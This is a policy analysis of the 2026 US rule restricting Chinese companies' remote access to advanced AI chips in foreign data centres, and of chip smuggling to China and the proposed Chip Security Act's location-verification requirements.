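Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS decides applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply. Under the ultimate-parent test, a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

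BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and 500 more in Batam. Neither site reaches the limit on its own, but together they exceed it if the operator runs them as one system.

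It is less clear whether BIS applies the limit to each customer separately or to all of them combined. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that covered "companies" receive, which suggests a combined limit. Katten describes a limit on what a data centre provides to "a" covered company. The rule's preamble uses both the singular and the plural. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would exceed a combined limit but not a separate limit for each customer.

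The supplier's duty depends on what it knows when it ships the chips, but the chips can need a licence later. If a Malaysian data centre opens with only local customers and later rents more than the limit to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence generally have to warn the recipient about this requirement, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

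The rule also covers some customers' customers. The preamble, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), includes access for a customer from another country that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. Suppose Dell sells servers to a Malaysian operator. The operator rents them to a Japanese start-up, which trains a model for a company in Shanghai. The operator must find out about the Shanghai company, and Dell must be able to show BIS the results of the operator's checks.

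The rule's effect is less clear if the start-up trains a model for Japanese customers and sells one subscription in Shanghai. The start-up would be providing a model to a Chinese company, but it would make little sense to count all its rented chips towards the limit. The rule doesn't define "remote access" and, unlike the Senate's bill, doesn't narrow its scope by distinguishing rented machines from finished software.

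If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before it ships. Suppliers already had to take obvious warning signs seriously. Now missing information also counts as a warning sign, even if the supplier has no other reason for suspicion.

This presumption should make it harder to hide a Chinese customer behind an uncooperative operator. But it could hurt an honest operator whose customers won't share their records. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not provide the information operators now need. Operators, like banks, may find it cheapest to refuse anyone with a Chinese connection, including small customers far below the limit.

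### What 12 million TPP can do

National Law Review calculated how many current chips the limit equals. The table adds the older A100 and each group's combined speed on 16-bit numbers, which developers commonly use for training.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Combined 16-bit speed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
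| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 5.0 × 10^17 |

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would perform the following number of operations in 90 days:

758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24

This is less than a quarter of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. The same chips could still train a useful model, since they could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run in about five months.

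The limit is fixed in TPP, so the number of chips it allows falls as chips get faster. That number has fallen by a factor of almost 11 since the A100. If a future chip had slightly more than three times the B300's rating, a single rack of 72 of them would exceed the limit. More data centres would then need to ask about the nationality of ordinary business customers.

The limit has also tightened for training. The B300 gets its high rating from its speed on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly to run finished models. On 16-bit numbers, it is no faster than the B200. A group of 223 B300s would therefore do about two-thirds as much 16-bit training as 758 H100s, although both groups are just above the limit.

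But gains in algorithmic efficiency make a fixed limit less restrictive over time. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, 750 H100s will be able to do in 2028 what takes 6,000 today.

The limit applies to how much capacity a customer can use, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year doesn't, even though the second could do about 36 times as much computation. A developer that can wait therefore has a reason to rent fewer chips for longer.

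It could also split its work among unconnected providers. To use 10,000 H100s without any provider needing a licence under section 744.24, it would have to find 14 unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training but feasible for running copies of a finished model. It would not work for the whole rental market, because Chinese rentals, which ChinaTalk most recently estimated at 1.2 million H100-equivalents, would require nearly 1,600 unconnected data centres, each just below the limit.

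WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and expects more companies to exceed it than would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption, which allowed 26.9 million TPP a year. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because the Diffusion Rule counted all the advanced chips a company bought, whereas section 744.24 counts only the capacity provided to or for companies from Macau and the D:5 countries. A Polish data centre with no such customers can now buy 10,000 H100s without a licence.

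### The 50 per cent test

BIS also explained how it interprets section 744.23, which since November 2023 has required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble that this phrase covers a shipment to a data centre if such a company bought the chips directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 per cent of total compute.

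This test has no minimum size, so it can apply to data centres too small to fall under section 744.24. The table shows how the two tests would apply to one Chinese tenant that uses H100s.

| Data centre | Chips for the Chinese tenant | More than 12 million TPP? | More than 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 700 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 H100s | 700 | No | No |
| 100,000 H100s | 40,000 | Yes | No |
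| 100,000 H100s | 60,000 | Yes | Yes |

The tenant with 700 chips creates a licensing problem for a small new firm that builds its data centre around a single Chinese client, but not for a large cloud company with many other tenants. DayOne, the Johor operator, is an example of a business with one dominant customer, although its revenue doesn't show how much of any one building that customer uses.

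Operators may also have a strong reason to keep a large Chinese tenant below half. BIS promises to judge applications under section 744.24 on their merits, but it normally refuses to license advanced chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad. If it applies that policy to majority users, a tenant with 49 per cent of a building has a much better chance of approval than one with 51. The operator could lower the Chinese company's share by adding capacity for other customers, without taking away any of its chips.

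The quoted wording leaves another gap because it refers to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese companies each used 30 per cent of a data centre, they would together use most of it, but neither would be its primary user. Section 744.24 would still apply if the data centre was large enough.

### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. It also covers transfers within those countries. According to a second analysis in National Law Review (2026), BIS will consider American security interests, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement when reviewing licence applications.

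For small buyers in these countries, the new requirement is stricter than the Diffusion Rule would have been. BIS removed the small-order exemption along with the rest of that rule, so a university in Kuala Lumpur that wants eight H100s will generally need a licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

No licence is needed if the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports the shipment to BIS. The monthly report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the number of units. It is due by the first business day of the next month.

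This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in Malaysia even with customers that have no ties to China. Microsoft can add chips in Johor as soon as it can buy them, but a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and may not know when BIS will decide. A Malaysian bank that expects to need more capacity next year could reasonably choose Microsoft for that reason alone. The Diffusion Rule also favoured large American clouds but, unlike the new exemption, it would have let each place at most 7 per cent of its computing power in any one middle-group country.

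Moving customers to American clouds could reduce risk if the main concern is model theft, since SemiAnalysis found that the largest clouds generally have better security than smaller ones. It could also make smuggling harder if the monthly reports are accurate. The advantage may not last, because President Trump has recently talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear whether this will become policy.

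American companies have no such exemption from section 744.24. Microsoft would need a licence if its data centre in Johor gave a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP, just as a Malaysian operator would. The exemption therefore affects who owns data centres in the region more than which large Chinese customers they can serve.

Operators could avoid the five-country requirement by building elsewhere. A Japanese data centre can import chips without a licence if it stays within the limits on Chinese customers, and a Japanese provider has already rented 15,000 B200s to Tencent. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, which discourages operators from moving just to avoid the requirement. The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, under which BIS will approve applications by default, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

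BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include restrictions on imports from the country, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. This gives host governments a reason to police their data centres even if they see no harm in serving Chinese customers. The threat should work best on countries that want many more American chips, but it could also make them more interested in alternatives.

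### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue doing so. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". An operator could miss the deadline because BIS was slow to issue the licence. Chips already on their way to a buyer have 30 days to arrive under the earlier rules.

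The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose. A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to assume the 12 million TPP limit applies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. For example, an operator that signed a contract in October for a building that opens in March was not yet providing anything when BIS published the rule, so it might need a licence before it can begin.

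Many operators have rental contracts that run for years, and they may have borrowed against the income. If BIS refuses a licence, the operator has to break the contract or risk losing access to American chips. The threat of future restrictions is strong for an operator that plans to expand, but weaker for one that already owns all the chips it wants.

### How companies can use the exemptions

Some Chinese companies can avoid the licence requirement in Section 744.24, which doesn't apply when a data centre provides computing power only for "commercial recommender systems" and the supplier reports the arrangement. These systems suggest products or videos to users, and they must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such work. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify. BIS says recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

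The obvious beneficiaries are online retailers and social media companies such as ByteDance, which is probably DayOne's largest customer. Exempting them makes sense if the aim is to slow military AI without disrupting ordinary online shopping, but companies can easily reassign computing power. ByteDance could move recommendation work to Malaysia and use the chips this frees up in China to train a chatbot. It would then have more capacity for the kind of model BIS wants to restrict, even if every report to BIS was accurate.

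A dishonest customer could also train a language model on chips it has declared for recommender systems. Billing records wouldn't reveal this. Measurements that detect training wouldn't be enough either, because companies train recommender systems too. The operator would need to inspect the customer's software or find a test that distinguishes the two kinds of training. Such a test is harder to design because large recommender systems increasingly use the same kind of neural network as chatbots.

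Chinese companies can also rent chips inside the United States. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't cover a data centre in Virginia. A Chinese company that loses access to 10,000 chips in Johor could rent the same number in Virginia without a licence. This is a serious omission in a policy meant to limit China's computing power, and Tan had warned about it.

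The move could improve oversight, because American officials have more influence over American providers. But those providers still have no general duty to identify their customers, so under the new rule a data centre in Johor may have to check its tenants' owners more carefully than one in Virginia.

A company might also try to avoid the rule by relocating. The licence requirement depends on the location of its headquarters and ultimate parent, and a start-up founded in Beijing can move its headquarters to Singapore. BIS anticipated this and expects suppliers to find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. According to the preamble, quoted in National Law Review, this should stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

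The ownership check appears to cover more companies than the licence requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule as applying to any customer owned or controlled by someone in China. Holland & Knight says more cautiously that BIS "appears to adopt an expansive reading of ultimate parent". Neither reading settles how to treat a Singapore company in which a Shanghai fund has a 10 per cent stake. The quoted instruction sets no minimum share, while the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal started at 25 per cent. Many suppliers will probably avoid such a customer rather than pay a lawyer to resolve the question.

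A data centre could avoid the rule by using chips that US law doesn't cover, but it would have few to choose from. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so US law still covers many chips designed and made abroad. The new rule also makes it harder for foundries to treat such a chip as uncontrolled, and requires a licence if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Holland & Knight warns that designers in Israel can't qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

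The main alternative is therefore Huawei, which had few chips to export. Washington would find it hard to influence an operator that switched to Huawei, because the operator would no longer depend on American suppliers. This is a drawback of the rule, though probably a small one until Chinese production grows.

Section 744.24 does not cover the less powerful Nvidia graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered by the million for use in China. A foreign operator could also avoid the rule by buying these cards for Chinese tenants, mainly to run models that are already trained.

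### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS previously advised that its controls didn't cover cloud services. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule narrows that position considerably without overturning it entirely. WilmerHale says BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. Congress hasn't passed the Act, and WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

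BIS can reply that it is still regulating hardware. The 2018 export control law covers changes of end use within a foreign country, and BIS says a data centre makes such a change when it begins to serve a prohibited customer. On this argument, BIS needs no power over cloud services because it is only deciding what a buyer may do with a controlled chip.

This argument is strongest for new shipments. A supplier that sends chips to Malaysia is exporting them, and BIS has wide discretion over exports. The argument is weaker for chips that a data centre bought legally two years ago and has rented to the same Chinese company ever since, because neither the user nor the use has changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition a licence for such an existing service would lift. BIS's power over new shipments is much clearer, which may be why it threatened future export restrictions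 instead of calling these services illegal.

The reading of section 744.23 is more contentious because BIS says it has always applied. In the preamble, BIS says the requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments where the Chinese company is the recipient or end user of the chips. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably" left remote access open.

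The best argument for BIS's position rests on the word "for". A data centre that buys 10,000 chips because ByteDance has agreed to rent them all is, in an ordinary sense, buying them for ByteDance. BIS could have written "to" if it had meant only shipments to Chinese companies.

But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to have read the section this way at the time. In October 2023 it requested public comments on rented machines, which would have been strange if it had just banned the largest rentals, and its May 2025 warning left out ordinary commercial models. As late as 31 May 2026, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) summarised the requirement as applying to exports "to entities" with Chinese headquarters or parents. The wording is not decisive, because the guidance also used "for" in its title, but it gave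 operators little reason to expect the 50 per cent test.

Under the test, a company that discloses a past sale gives BIS evidence of a violation under an interpretation that a court might reject, but a company that stays silent risks a harsher penalty if BIS is right. A court may not rule on the interpretation soon, because the 2018 law exempts BIS's export rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge federal regulations. Congress could settle BIS's future authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, though that wouldn't show what the 2023 wording meant.

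The administration may have been divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say this about their own rules, and WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule. If BIS's staff had doubts, they may grant licences generously or propose changes after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

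### The first weeks

BIS doesn't appear to have amended the rule by early December. In late November it told suppliers on its website that the reporting instructions for the exemptions "may change".

Law firms have been quicker to respond, and their advice suggests what operators are considering. Morrison Foerster tells companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese and other covered customers from the rest. Some operators could do this to improve their records, and others to keep capacity at each unlinked site below the limit. Katten lists lenders among those the rule may affect, so banks may start to ask about a data centre's tenants before they finance it.

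These responses are only weeks old and don't yet show where any computing power has moved. Operators have until mid-February to obtain licences, and a Chinese tenant has little reason to leave before it knows whether its operator will get one. The rule's effect will also be hard to isolate, because Oracle cancelled its lease to Tencent before BIS released the rule, and Nvidia stopped licensed shipments to China two days before the rule took effect.

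BIS will see some kinds of displacement much better than others. Its monthly reports will show how many chips American companies add in the five countries, and licence applications will identify some of the data centres that want to keep Chinese customers. But the rule doesn't require anyone to tell BIS if those customers instead rent from many small, unconnected providers or move their computing to Virginia.

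## Tracking chips after sale: smuggling and the Chip Security Act

An export licence limits where a seller may send a chip, but BIS has no routine way to find out where the chip is a year later. Smugglers exploit this by buying chips where sales are legal and shipping them on to China, which is partly why BIS now requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering as part of its annual defence bill in December 2026, would make exporters use some method to check that nobody has diverted their chips after delivery.

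### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The resulting median was 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Reporters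 can find these dealers fairly easily because selling the chips is legal inside China.

The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's middle assumption is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80. If half the alleged total, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, reached China, the full amount including undetected smuggling would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

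Other estimates overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The overlap is weaker support than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers. One of the original sources was a CNAS (2025) search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

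Customs records provide a check that does not rely on dealers' claims. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the rate implied by the largest American prosecution, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though some of it could be ordinary servers or recording errors. The gap still suggests large-scale smuggling through Malaysia.

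Smuggling also seems to respond to the rules on legal sales. The Financial Times, as cited by Epoch AI, reported that more than $1 billion of chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, when Washington was blocking sales of the H20.

Nvidia has played down the problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By October 2026 the company was making a narrower claim, telling MIT Technology Review that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the capacity China already had, Infobae reports.

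Whether that is true depends on whether one counts two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for about 250,000 of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. Known diversion equals about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself if they are included, and less than 3 per cent if they are not. The shipments that researchers can trace individually amount to even less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50, worth about $13.4 million in total, but thinks the true volume is almost certainly larger. Nvidia's claim is therefore defensible for well-documented cases, but the amount of undetected smuggling is unknown.

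### Supermicro and Megaspeed

On 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two colleagues on charges of conspiring to break export controls, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of these went to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) stresses that these are allegations, not findings of guilt.

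If the allegations are true, ordinary checks failed in several ways. According to the indictment, the intermediary had no capacity to store or use so many servers. A seller could have discovered this by comparing the order with the buyer's floor space and electricity supply. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that BIS added such a mismatch to its published warning signs in May 2025. Most of these sales had already taken place by then. Prosecutors also say that the conspirators showed inspectors replica servers. An inspector who only counts machines can't tell a replica from a working server or know whether a real one will later be moved.

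If the seller's own staff took part, that would be the most serious failure. A customer check at the point of sale depends on the seller wanting to know the answer, and Liaw's alleged role suggests that even senior staff may not.

The facts are in dispute in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could have been in China, in storage, or at sites outside the catalogue. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

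According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Huang says Nvidia has "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed deployed, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. The Commerce Department investigated for months, then passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The listing restricts what Megaspeed can buy but doesn't establish that the company smuggled anything.

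Even if Megaspeed is innocent, its case shows the limits of checking a buyer only once. At the time, sales to a Singapore company generally needed no licence unless a Chinese parent controlled the company, and C4ADS found Megaspeed's ownership opaque, with possible links to China. After delivery, no public or official register recorded where each chip was. Investigators had to compare import records with site counts, and a year later the two sides still disagreed about the result.

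### Measuring distance by response time

Location verification would give investigators a more current record. The simplest version needs a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and because the number is new each time, the chip's owner can't replay an old answer. The server also measures how long the exchange takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

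Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Johor, and the answer comes back in 5 milliseconds. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km

Hainan, China's nearest province, is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore. A chip there would need at least 19 milliseconds to answer a signal from Singapore over fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, but even with a perfect radio link, the 5-millisecond answer would put the chip within 750 kilometres of Singapore.

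The operator can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer could mean that the chip has moved, the network is busy or the cable takes an indirect route. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, says the method identifies the country a chip is in. The method works less well near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China.

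### What a location check misses

A chip that is switched off or disconnected from outside networks can't respond. A smuggler would probably disconnect it, so the check would show that a chip had gone missing but not where it went. That is still useful if BIS finds out quickly. The Supermicro scheme allegedly ran for more than a year, and if the first servers had stopped responding, BIS could have delayed later shipments to the same buyer.

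Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also use a machine in Malaysia to answer location checks on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large projects, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. The argument is weaker if one flaw exposes the keys of many chips.

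Even an accurate location check doesn't show who is renting a chip, and it can't switch off a stolen one. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they operate.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The bill became less demanding as it moved through Congress. The original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that covered chips have location verification mechanisms. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it also included a possible second stage, in which Commerce might require features that resisted tampering or slowed a chip down.

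That July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by", so the safeguard no longer had to be part of the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a still more flexible version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro arrests. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that this version accepted companies' existing security practices and didn't require tracking technology.

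Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, then proposed a detailed text for the defence bill. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, is the Act's main sponsor in the House. His June text would require advanced data-centre chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them to an arms-embargoed country. Commerce could approve other methods, but the text lists these:

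| Method | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit or inventory | The chips were there on the day of the visit | Replicas, or removal after the visit |
| Regular attestation by an American or approved company | The company says it can account for every chip | Depends on the company's honesty and records |
| Timed request from a trusted server | A chip with the right key is within a certain distance | Disconnected chips and stolen keys |

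Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. It could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to report chips whose location they couldn't confirm. If Commerce accepted a simple visual audit everywhere, the Act would do little to prevent the deception alleged in the Supermicro case. An audit in which inspectors also sent each chip a signed request would be much harder to fool, because a replica has no key.

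The text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a location-based lock or a physical change to the chip for location checks. This wording doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them under other powers. The duty excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered by the million. It applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover a chip already in Malaysia that stayed with the same owner.

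### The dispute over feasibility and cost

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the bill's requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions that of course the company could meet them, but never put this in writing. Infobae, which reports his account from MIT Technology Review, says that Nvidia has not confirmed it. Foster is promoting the bill, so his account alone is not proof.

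Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their servers to monitor their chips. It can also estimate which country a chip is in. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, and that they could use it to confirm the location of their chips during BIS checks.

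This suggests that location checks can work when customers cooperate. It is less clear that they can catch smugglers, because the customer controls the machine that runs the software. As Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, anyone with something to hide could decline to install Fleet Intelligence while it was voluntary. Nvidia has not said how it will punish neoclouds that refuse.

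Older chips may also be easier to impersonate. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. This may be a limit of the software more than of the chips, since Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s.

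Trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before Congress requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a catch-22, because nobody can prove the technology works at that scale without deploying it. A trial in a few countries would avoid this problem, and Huizenga's text would allow one by letting Commerce vary the method by region. The trial should include attempts to fake a location, which an ordinary rollout to willing customers would not test.

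A separate concern is that location checks could make chips less secure. *Congress's Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encrypted telephones with a built-in back door. A researcher found a serious flaw in Clipper in 1994. The comparison is imperfect, because Clipper was meant to let officials read private messages, while a location check needs no access to a customer's data. But any new software that accepts outside requests on expensive servers gives attackers another possible way in.

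The Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that timed requests were the cheapest of the Act's options, according to Infobae. A company can reuse the same software for thousands of chips, while each audit requires a trip to every data centre. MIT Technology Review judged timed requests the hardest option to evade. If both judgements are correct, the strongest objection to the Act may be that it lets companies choose a more expensive and less reliable method.

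The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mainly for ten extra BIS employees. It puts the cost to private companies below $214 million a year, but by law that figure leaves out the cost of meeting export licence conditions, which could include the tracking itself.

### Tracked chips and foreign buyers

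Critics also worry that foreign customers will avoid American chips if they think the US government is monitoring them. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would raise more suspicion than tracking that companies adopt for commercial reasons.

China has already reacted this way. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing has since repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act and the two other chip bills before Congress as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. This is weak evidence of how buyers in other countries would react, because Beijing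 already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and had a reason to publicise any security fear.

Buyers elsewhere have few untracked alternatives, because the Act would apply to both Nvidia and AMD, and Huawei has few chips to export. Governments and companies that object to American oversight on principle are the most likely to switch to Chinese chips if those become easier to buy, and they have never been the main smuggling risk.

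Buyers may object more or less strongly depending on what the system collects. A timed request needs to reveal only a chip's identity and approximate distance. Fleet Intelligence also sends readings such as power use and temperature to Nvidia, and Rahman and Tajdari used similar readings to recognise when a customer was training a model. A European bank might accept a location check but refuse to send an American company a continuous record of its activity.

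The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* suggests that tracking could help American exports, because Washington could trust more countries with chips it could locate. Huizenga's text calls for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but doesn't guarantee them. A Malaysian data centre would have much more reason to welcome tracking if it no longer needed a licence for each purchase. The text also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and enough untracked foreign chips are available. To do so, Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and figures to justify the decision.

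### The defence bill in December 2026

Support for new controls grew in November, after Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive became public. By 4 December the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to put three chip measures into the defence bill, Eastland reports:

- The Chip Security Act would require a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sent abroad.
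- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.
- The MATCH Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over tighter limits on chipmaking equipment for China, and then extend American controls to foreign suppliers.

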